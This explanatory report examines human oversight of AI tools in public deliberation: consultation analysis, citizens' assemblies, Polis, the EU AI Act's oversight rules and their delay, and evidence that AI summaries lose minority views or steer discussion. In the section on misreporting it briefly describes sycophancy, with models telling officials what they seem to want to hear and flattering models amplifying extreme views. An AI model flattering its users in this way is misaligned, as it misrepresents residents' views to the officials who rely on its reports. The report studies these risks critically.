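# Human oversight of AI in public deliberation, and when certified AI might justify less of it

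## How AI is used in public deliberation, and where people can check it

In public deliberation, citizens weigh reasons together on a public question, rather than only voting or answering a poll. It takes place in town halls, in panels of residents chosen by lot, in written consultations and on websites where thousands of people react to one another's proposals. Governments and civic groups increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort comments into themes, translate between participants, run small-group discussions and draft statements that a divided group might accept.

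Most guidance on these tools requires a person to check what they produce. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) that good participation "will always require human oversight, accountability, and the possibility to contest outcomes". But checking takes staff time, and saving staff time is a main reason for buying the tools. One possible solution is certification, in which an independent body attests that a particular version of a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Whether a certificate could justify less checking depends on what the AI does at each step and the purpose of the check.

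### Three kinds of process, and the trouble each has with scale

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, broadly representative group that learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had collected more than 800 such processes since 1971 when it published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). The chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes one held in Deschutes County, Oregon, in late 2024. The organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30, who spent two weekends learning about youth homelessness and discussing it, then made 23 recommendations.

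Assemblies stay small because people deliberate in small groups. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the usual size of an assembly at 50 to 200 people, and similar exercises need trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and pay for participants. In its chapter, the OECD advises splitting members into groups of six to eight. For 10,000 residents to deliberate in groups of eight, a city would need 1,250 groups, each with its own facilitator.

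A public consultation is an official invitation to anyone to comment on a proposal, usually in writing. Reading the responses is difficult because there can be so many. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year. According to the OECD, one that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months, or 400 responses per analyst per month. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, gathered 1.9 million submissions online, which would take one analyst nearly 400 years at the same pace. Another problem is that people who respond to a consultation rarely respond to each other.

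Online opinion platforms try to get round both limits by having participants do the sorting. The best known is Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's vTaiwan project used to deliberate on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Polis*. Participants type short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0 in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It fills in missing votes with each statement's average and drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes. It then compresses the grid into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and divides the map into between two and five opinion groups.

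To find common ground, Polis estimates for every statement the chance that a member of each group agrees with it:

(1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

It multiplies these estimates across the groups, so a big majority cannot produce a high score by itself. A statement with estimates of 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in another scores 0.72, while one with 0.95 and 0.2 scores 0.19, however large the first group is.

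Polis can handle large numbers of participants. Over 18,000 people took part in a Finnish exercise in 2024, and The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the tool, puts vTaiwan's total above 200,000. But participants vote on short statements and don't have to give reasons. Enríquez and colleagues describe the general trade-off as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". AI's promoters hope it can ease this trade-off.

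### The tasks, from invitation to report

Selecting participants is the oldest of the tasks and involves no language model (the kind of AI that generates text). Volunteers for an assembly tend not to resemble the population, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age and district. An algorithm then draws a panel that meets the quotas while trying to keep each volunteer's chances of selection fair. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organisers have used one such algorithm, by Flanigan and colleagues, in at least 40 assemblies. Anyone with the list of members can count them to check whether the panel meets the quotas.

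Language models have eleven plausible uses in an assembly. Before it meets, a model can cluster suggestions from the public to help set the agenda. While members learn, it can simplify and summarise the briefing material, help them think of questions for the experts, and answer their own questions when no expert is in the room. During the discussions, it can facilitate, measure the quality of the talk, play devil's advocate, combine the results of many small groups, and draft consensus statements. Afterwards, it can adapt the findings for different audiences. It can also translate at every stage. Most of these uses also apply to consultations and online platforms.

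Synthesis, which means turning many contributions into themes, counts, summaries or a joint statement, is the most common use of AI among the 50 real cases in the OECD's study. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts 15 cases of synthesis, nine of chatbots that guide people through a process, eight of translation and four of facilitation.

The UK Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool is a good example of synthesis because its makers had to decide where to focus human attention. A language model proposes a list of themes, which staff review. Several models then classify each response, and the tool attaches a theme only when a majority agree. At the end, staff question the analysis and choose quotations. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the team chose to focus its limited staff time on the themes, and the department says the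 tool does in a few hours what often took months.

A second British tool, Consult, comes from the government's AI unit, which tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It found themes well, and analysts finished their review faster. It was weaker at noticing when a theme was missing, and the analysts asked for more control over some steps. The OECD cites an estimate that using Consult everywhere would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year, which suggests how much pressure there is to keep human review short.

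In other tasks, citizens interact with the AI directly. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe used machine translation to take contributions in all 24 official languages. Face-to-face assemblies usually combine technology with other language support, and DemocracyNext's *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* lists live interpreters, "language buddies" and multilingual facilitators alongside it. In Chile in 2021, 514 people discussed pensions and healthcare online for three days with an automated facilitator that shared out speaking time and encouraged everyone to join in.

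AI is most involved in the substance of deliberation when it drafts statements of common ground. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, participants write down their opinions, and the model drafts a group statement and revises it in response to their criticism. The OECD reports that the system improved clarity, fairness and consensus-building in work with 5,734 people in the UK.

### In, on and over the loop

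Discussions of oversight describe a human as in, on, or over the loop. A human in the loop approves or corrects each AI output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop monitors the AI while it works and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the AI's task and limits and reviews its overall record rather than single outputs.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if that person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no output appears without their approval, even when that approval is a routine signature, and on the loop if the output goes out anyway. Polis can run either way. Under its "strict" setting, a moderator must accept each new statement before others see it, so the moderator is in the loop. With the setting off, statements go out at once and the moderator can only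 remove them.

Baum and Laux have no separate category for "over the loop". They treat periodic review of past results and setting limits in advance as forms of being "on the loop". The distinction is still useful for deliberation because some faults show up only in a review of past results. Small and colleagues found a bug in Polis that counted statements removed by moderators as though participants had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, this placed people who had cast few votes too near the centre of the map. A moderator could have judged every statement perfectly without noticing the bug, and its effect grew as moderators removed more statements.

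Writers use these terms loosely, and sometimes in ways that suit them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that "human in the loop" has become a way to imply safety without explaining what the human does or achieves, much as greenwashing implies environmental responsibility. Part of the remedy is to specify which output the person oversees. Baum and Laux point out that a person's position depends on the process in question, so the same driver can be in the loop for a car's lane changes and on it for the route. The transport department's staff are in the loop for the list of themes, but not for matching individual responses to those themes. A resident who is told, truthfully, that the tool "has a human in the loop" therefore learns very little about what happened to their own letter.

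It also matters how the checker forms an opinion. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside the machine from people who form it through the machine. An analyst who reads 300 raw comments before opening the dashboard has something to compare it with. An analyst who starts from the dashboard may have the same power to stop the report at the same stage, but no independent view of whether to do so.

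### Who checks, and what the check is for

Four groups of people can check the AI's work, and they know different things. The official who runs a consultation can open every comment and has a duty to the council or ministry. The facilitator of an assembly was in the room and remembers the tone. Participants know what they meant in their own contributions. When they check and correct the AI's account of those contributions, it is called participant review. The wider public, including journalists and campaigners, sees only what the organisers publish, usually late, but has no stake in the process looking successful.

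Checks also serve different purposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three older fields. The person prevents harm in aviation, authorises an action in autonomous weapons, and makes corrections that help train the model in machine learning. The first two purposes carry over to deliberation as correcting errors and authorising outputs. Deliberation adds two of its own, which are to ensure that someone answers for the result afterwards and that citizens themselves author its conclusions.

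People who ask only whether "a human" reviewed something are confusing two questions, who corrects errors and who answers for the result. If a director signs off an AI-written summary after reading only the summary, the signature authorises the document and gives people someone to blame, but it will not have caught an error. Participants who go through a transcript of their own discussion will catch many errors, but no councillor can summon them to explain the outcome. A tool's makers might well prove that it summarises more accurately than the staff do. That would be relevant to correcting errors, but it wouldn't settle who answers for the summary.

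### Ten thousand comments

An invented example will show where people can check the AI's work. A city proposes to redraw its bus network and asks residents to comment. Ten thousand comments arrive by web form, email, voice message and letter, some in languages other than English. Two hundred come from one neighbourhood, which would lose its only direct bus to the hospital. The city uses AI to process the comments and then convenes 40 residents to advise on the disputed routes.

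| Step | What the software does | Who can step in, and how | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Nothing yet | Officials word the question, choose the tool and fix its limits | Over |
| Intake | Flags duplicates and suspected bots | A clerk reviews flagged comments before anyone discards them | In |
| Transcribing and translating | Turns speech, letters and other languages into English text | Bilingual staff check a sample; residents correct their own text | On |
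| Finding themes | Proposes a list | Analysts merge, rename and add themes before the tool applies them | In |
| Sorting comments | Attaches each comment to themes | An analyst watches for odd results; residents look up their own comment | On |
| Summarising | Writes counts and a draft report | An analyst compares the draft with the comments; an official signs it | In |
| Selecting the panel | Draws 40 names from the volunteers | Organisers set quotas, then confirm the list | Over, then in |
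| Briefing the panel | Simplifies the plans; answers questions | A transport planner approves the pack; staff watch the answers | In, then on |
| Facilitating | Shares out speaking time; prompts quiet members | A facilitator overrules it; members object | On |
| Drafting a statement | Proposes wording | Members amend it, reject it or vote for it | In |
| Reporting back | Writes versions for different readers | Staff approve each version; the public compares it with the record | In, then over |

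Screening responses at intake may shape a consultation's result more than any later step. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), a Welsh councillor's blog post, relays a press account of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 UK consultation on disposable vapes. The health department had classed 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and nearly all of those opposed restrictions. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% were in favour. If all the bot responses opposed the plan, support was about 19% before screening and about 80% after it, and no later check on the quality of the summary would have made a comparable difference.

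Screening is harder when real people write with AI. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, reports a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints at Newport City Council in Wales. Software that looks for machine-like prose could flag a letter that a resident polished with a chatbot along with messages from bots, so a person ought to review flagged mail before the council discards it.

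The 200 hospital comments are most at risk of being lost when the tool identifies themes. At 2% of the total, they are a minority view, meaning a position that a small share of participants hold and that a summary may drop or dilute. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with the same numbers, in which a summary folds 200 of 10,000 comments, all about one immigrant neighbourhood, into a generic "community impact" heading. An analyst who reviews the list of themes would see a reasonable heading and approve it. Only someone who had read enough of the raw comments to expect the missing theme would notice its absence, so an analyst working from the list alone has the same blind spot that testers found in Consult.

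At the sorting stage, the number of comments begins to limit what kind of oversight is practical for the city. At 30 seconds a comment, an analyst could confirm all 10,000 placements in about 83 hours, or two working weeks, which is tedious but possible. The same check on the Grand Débat would take nearly 16,000 hours, so most organisers would check a random sample instead. A sample of 300 would contain about six of the hospital comments. If the tool had misfiled every hospital comment and nothing else, the analyst would record an accuracy of 98% and probably stop checking.

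Residents could catch that mistake if the city let them. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the tool categorised their input and letting them flag misrepresentations. Two hundred people from one neighbourhood would then notice that the word "hospital" was missing. In spoken discussions, participants can check the output on the spot. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch-made tool that transcribes and analyses small-group conversations while the participants are still there to challenge the analysis. Participant review would leave a gap in the city's case, because people who sent a comment weeks ago may never look up how it was categorised, and those with the least time are the least likely to.

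When the panel drafts its statement, one check can serve several purposes. If the forty members argue over the AI's wording line by line, they are both correcting and authorising it, and if they change it enough, they become its authors. If they accept the first draft because they are short of time late on Sunday, they have authorised it but may have done little else. In either case, the councillors who then vote on the bus network will answer for the decision, at the next election or sooner.

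There are three kinds of argument for keeping people at these points. First, AI can misreport what residents said or nudge a discussion towards a conclusion, and someone has to be able to notice and correct this. Second, a result counts as the citizens' own only if they had real control over it, and someone identifiable must answer for how officials reached and used it. Third, citizens learn to reason and listen by doing so themselves, which is why DemocracyNext welcomes AI that translates for participants but objects to AI that drafts their contributions.

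## What laws and official rules require

Few laws require anyone to check an AI-written summary of public comments. The most detailed duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and most tools for public deliberation are not. Older laws on public consultation probably protect commenters more, because they require officials to consider the comments, whatever software they use to read them.

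### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act sets out the oversight duty, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints it in full. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the amount of oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (usually the company that develops the system) can build the safeguards in, or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

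Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for doing so;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
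- intervene while it runs, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

That is the only case in which Article 14 requires human confirmation before action is taken. In every other case, the overseer must be able to intervene but need not do so on any given output, so a person on the loop can be enough. Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

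If Article 14 applied to the city's bus consultation, an analyst who could open any comment and reject the AI's draft would have most of the required powers, but could still approve a report that left out the 200 comments about the hospital. A stop button would help if an AI facilitator started cutting people off in a live discussion, but would do little for software that sorts ten thousand comments in a few minutes. Article 14 also does not mention fidelity, meaning how accurately an output represents what participants said. To bring a distorted summary under Article 14, a city would have to argue that it threatens a fundamental right.

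### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 8 covers justice and democratic processes. Part (a) covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Part (b) covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign's staff and logistics.

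Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), part (b) covers a system only if the provider intends it to influence a vote and people are directly exposed to its output. On intention, the Commission writes that the system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". Influence on turnout counts as well as influence on choice. Intention depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, including in advertising, regardless of whether the influence works or who deploys the system.

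Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either. The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway, so having it cannot exempt them. Human involvement can matter only as evidence that the AI's own task is minor.

Article 6(3) is the exit for minor tasks. A provider can exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. The system

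- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents or detecting duplicates;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The Commission wants its conditions read narrowly. Software that files documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably can't, because that is a judgement about what the official should read. However, the provider assesses its own system, and there is no separate test afterwards of how much harm the system might do.

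These guidelines are persuasive rather than binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Three tools tested against the list

A tool that sorts consultation responses for a ministry falls outside both parts of point 8, because no court is involved and the provider doesn't intend it to sway a vote. The Commission's closest example is a sociological agency's AI that collects, analyses and presents information objectively, which is not high-risk as long as it only informs. The Article 6(3) exceptions don't apply, because they cover only systems on the list.

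In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of worked examples, the European Commission says that software that transcribes court hearings is not high-risk, but that its answer could change if an AI went on to summarise the transcripts or select the key arguments for the judge. Summarising for a judge can therefore trigger the human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act, but summarising a consultation for a minister deciding on a bus network or a pension reform does not. The difference is defensible, since a judgment binds a particular person and a consultation only advises, but it leaves the most common use of AI in deliberation with no duty of oversight under the Act.

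An AI facilitator in a citizens' assembly held before a referendum is a closer case. Members talk to it directly, which meets the exposure condition. If its purpose is to allocate speaking time and help members reason, it can affect their votes but isn't intended to, so it most likely stays off the list. Small details could change that. If the provider advertised the facilitator as a way to raise turnout, the provider would be claiming an effect on voting behaviour. A facilitator that a campaign group commissioned to persuade members to take its side would be close to the persuasive chatbots that the Commission clearly places in scope. If a facilitator in scope also tracked each member's opinions to group like-minded people, it would probably be profiling them, which would rule out the Article 6(3) exceptions. None of the Commission's examples is a facilitator, so organisers have to reason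 by analogy.

The Commission's draft classes voter advice applications, which match a person's views to the closest party, as high-risk, but not politically neutral chatbots that tell people, on behalf of the election authority, when and where to vote. A general chatbot can do both in one conversation. The draft leaves it off the high-risk list if it declines to give voting advice or sticks to neutral facts. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes this but calls the rule "somewhat buried" and asks the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough.

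Tools that fall outside the high-risk rules still have transparency duties under Article 50, most of which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026), the facilitator and the chatbot would have to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that too. But this last duty does not apply when the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A council that has an officer review an AI-written consultation report may therefore not have to tell residents that AI wrote it. The exemption assumes the review is sound, in a case where residents would have most use for the disclosure.

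### The delay to December 2027

Even for systems on the list, Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards, which show providers how to comply, were not ready, and neither were the national bodies meant to supervise the rules and assess systems. According to the recitals, which set out a regulation's reasons, this made compliance more burdensome than expected. The argument is quite strong for Article 14 in particular, because a provider can hardly know whether oversight is "effective" until someone defines the word, whereas it can measure a system's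 error rate without an official standard.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change along with Amnesty International, Access Now and others. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the Commission should have addressed the lack of readiness with guidance and resources instead of reopening a law before its main safeguards had applied. The groups also object that the Commission relied on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) lists human oversight among the delayed protections.

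A system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but others have no final deadline. This gives companies an incentive to launch early. A company that launches a voter advice application in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could run it indefinitely without meeting Article 14, while a rival that launches a month later would have to comply from the start. Some elections, including France's presidential election in spring 2027, will also take place before the requirements apply.

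The amendment also weakened one public check. A provider that uses Article 6(3) to exempt its own system must still register it in an EU database. According to EDRi, the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. This will make it much harder for outsiders to judge whether the exemption was justified.

### Rules outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU and with more members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States signed it on the first day. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. It requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk, and leaves each state to decide what those are. Its article on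 democracy is broader than point 8, since it covers fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The wording covers consultations and assemblies but gives an organiser nothing specific to do.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Agencies must ensure human oversight and accountability for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A program that only sorts comments on a proposed regulation would probably not qualify.

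The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 does apply to those comments. An agency that proposes a rule must generally invite written comments, consider them and explain the rule it adopts. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), as background to a ruling on a different question, that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Significance depends on what a comment contains, not how many people sent it. One engineer's letter showing that a safety calculation is wrong can matter more than 50,000 identical emails. An agency that uses a tool to rank themes by frequency therefore takes a legal risk, because the tool may rank such a letter near the bottom, and a court could overturn the rule if the agency fails to answer it.

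British law imposes a similar duty. In a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, the court accepted four principles, now named after the claimant, Gunning. An authority must consult while its plans are still open to change, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, adds that officials should have meaningful human control at the right stages. A resident could rely on the Gunning principles in court, whereas the playbook is only guidance.

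These duties cover the sorting tools that the AI Act leaves out, and they apply whether a person or a program made the mistake. But they usually take effect only after the decision, and only if somebody sues. Before suing, a resident of the neighbourhood that loses its hospital bus would have to find out that the summary left the hospital out.

Langer and colleagues note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though their rules are less specific than Article 14.

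### Why compliance is hard to test

If a city did have to prove that its oversight worked, Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This takes little effort and the answers are easy to verify, but an office could pass even if its overseer quickly approved everything.

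The alternative is to test the oversight itself, by having overseers work with the system for a set time and recording whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. For a consultation, an auditor could plant wrong labels among the sorted comments and count how many the analyst corrects. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If the analyst catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If the analyst catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%, but someone has to create 200 convincing errors and make sure they are all removed before the city publishes anything.

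Planted labels also test only one skill. To test whether an analyst would notice that the hospital was missing, the auditor would have to delete a real theme from the list. The result might not apply to another consultation, another analyst or next year's version of the software, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often such tests should be repeated.

Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, and it isn't obvious how an auditor would establish that someone "remains aware" of a bias. The researchers warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could afterwards justify whatever it had done as the best available option. They suggest a checklist for everyone and an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result.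 That seems a sensible way to keep costs down, but it would miss an office that ticks every box and catches no errors, because a clear checklist result would not lead to a test. A short test with planted errors at a random selection of offices would be more likely to find it.

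## How AI can misreport or steer a public debate

The most familiar argument for having people check the AI's work assumes that the AI can make mistakes that change the outcome, that a person checking its output would catch them, and that no cheaper check would, such as a second program or a searchable archive of the original comments. If one of these assumptions is false for a particular task, the argument gives a city no reason to pay people to check that task, although the city may have other reasons.

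The first premise, as stated, is almost trivially true, because any tool can be wrong. It justifies staff time only if the AI's errors could affect a decision and the AI makes them more often than the people it replaces, or in a more damaging pattern. Testing that comparison requires a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same task without the AI, which most studies lack.

### Minority views that drop out

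A one-page summary of a thousand opinions has to omit most of what people wrote. Language models tend to follow the dominant patterns in their input, so they may leave out a concern that five people raise in favor of one that three hundred people repeat.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well AI summaries represent people's opinions. The researchers asked 300 Americans to answer each of ten policy questions and had 18 language models summarise the answers. They then asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and rate how well a summary represented it, and trained a small model on those ratings to score the remaining summaries from 0 to 1. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, they collected a further 1,000 opinions each and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most people's.

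Every model did worse at covering the views of people who answered yes. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Randomly picked opinions showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain it. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall score.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and most models covered these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. These opinions overlapped by less than 10% with those of people who felt alone in their view. People who felt alone often wrote ordinary things, while someone who used AI to help brew kombucha saw nothing unusual in it. A council that tried to protect minority views by asking residents whether they held one would therefore miss many of the rarest comments.

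These figures have three limitations. The scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with human ratings, though this was far better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 or so. Nobody wrote human summaries of the same opinions, so a team of civil servants might have done better or worse. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Scores rose as the researchers added more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off, which is discouraging for large consultations.

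An AI tool can be accurate on average and still lose every comment on one topic, and whether anyone notices depends on the measure used. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 comments in the bus consultation are about the hospital. Tool A loses all 200 and files the rest correctly, so it is 98% accurate. Tool B misfiles 5% of all comments at random, so it is 95% accurate, but it correctly files about 190 of the hospital comments. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would choose tool A, and the councillors would not see any of the hospital comments.

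The two tools differ in recall, the share of the comments on a theme that the tool finds. On the hospital theme, tool A has a recall of 0% and tool B 95%. Averaging recall across themes can hide this difference. If there are 20 themes, and tool A scores 100% on 19 of them and 0% on the hospital theme, its average is 95%, the same as tool B's. The city would need to see each tool's recall on its worst theme.

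A lost comment matters if officials would have acted on it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations and traced what became of them. Among comments matched to a passage the agency later revised, about 11% had their wording taken straight into the final rule, compared with 26% of those matched to a passage the agency added. These percentages are rough, because an AI model assigned the labels and human checkers confirmed about 80% of a small sample. They still suggest that single comments change rules fairly often, and that a tool that drops one comment in fifty could drop an influential one.

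### Agreement that nobody reached and content that nobody wrote

The easiest way to write one statement that covers many opinions is to make it vague. Weinberg imagines a statewide consultation on healthcare in which participants split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first, and the AI reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Every participant might accept that phrase, but the legislature needs to know about the split.

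Some evidence suggests that models drift towards moderation and agreement even without being told to find consensus. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise news articles and found a systematic pull towards centrist framing. A single AI evaluator judged the slant, so part of the pull could come from the evaluator. A centrist summary may look neutral to an official checking it for bias, yet make a polarised public seem moderate. Simulations have a similar problem. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that AI agents replaying human group discussions reached agreement more readily than the people did.

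Developers can avoid vagueness by training a system to look for wording that dissenters will also accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports critics' objections to the Habermas Machine but acknowledges that it gave weight to dissenting voices. General-purpose models, which most councils would use, have no such training by default.

Language models can invent content because they produce text that is likely in context. Reports on bus cuts often mention school journeys, so a model summarising a debate about bus cuts might write that parents worried about the school run when no parent had mentioned it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* scores summaries on representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy, but not separately on accuracy, so a summary with a plausible invented claim could score well on all four.

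The risk probably grows when one model works from another's output. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave groups of AI agents moral questions that a single model answered correctly when it had all the facts. Facts dropped out during the discussions, and the groups got 19.2% of these questions wrong. No citizens took part, but a consultation pipeline that turns comments into themes, themes into a report and the report into a ministerial briefing has the same weakness, because each stage works only from what the previous stage kept.

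Content that an AI invents is easier to catch than content it leaves out. An analyst can ask for the comments behind any claim and search for them, and a program can check that a quotation appears word for word in the archive. These checks don't catch a missing theme because there is no claim or quotation to look up.

### Language, flattery and political lean

Weinberg's hypothetical healthcare example has 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish ones concern undocumented residents' access to care, and the AI files them under "access and affordability". The tool shapes its themes around the language with the most comments, then fits the other comments into them. Machine translation makes this worse for languages with little text online, because it is less reliable for them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested only American respondents,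 so it offers no estimate of how often this happens. But minority views are affected in much the same way, and a speaker of a minority language who holds a minority view would be exposed to both problems.

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell its user what the user seems to want to hear. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI in deliberation, list it among the main risks and cite research in which flattering models amplified extreme views. In a consultation, the user is the official. If that official asks the tool to "summarise public support for the new network", the wording suggests which answer the official wants, and residents who disagree are not there to object. A neutral prompt helps, but the public would need to see it to know that it was neutral.

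Political lean is easier to measure. Spangher and colleagues gave models proposed federal rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with the comments people had submitted. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a human comment. Most models agreed most with government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, matching as little as 26%. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. The models also wrote in general terms, with fewer citations and less personal experience than people.

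This test measures what models volunteer, not how they summarise other people's views. It applies directly when a chatbot helps a resident decide what to say about a proposal, or suggests questions for an assembly to put to experts. At least seven US agencies already use AI to help analyse comments. If a model that most readily produces the government's reasoning also ranks comments by importance, it might well rank a union's objection low, but nobody has shown that this happens.

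### A facilitator with no agenda

Summaries can be compared with the original comments, but an AI's role in a live discussion is harder to check because it affects what people go on to say. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitation of live discussions at Google DeepMind with 879 people and $7,200 of real donations. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss by text how to split a budget among three charities. In the larger of the two experiments, each group took one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that followed a list of principles, such as asking for reasons when a group agreed too quickly.

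Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high, but the Global Fund for Women received a smaller share of the money than in unassisted groups, by 5.5 percentage points under the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points under the summariser. The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI tended to restate the splits that participants proposed, including extreme ones, and a figure that a facilitator repeats becomes a reference point for everybody else.

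The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators one would expect an occasional fluke. Their result (p < 0.001) would still be significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons, which requires p below about 0.003. The discussions lasted five minutes among three strangers, whereas members of a weekend assembly have time to recover from a bad anchor. If a shift of the size they found carried over to a city dividing £10 million, it would move £550,000.

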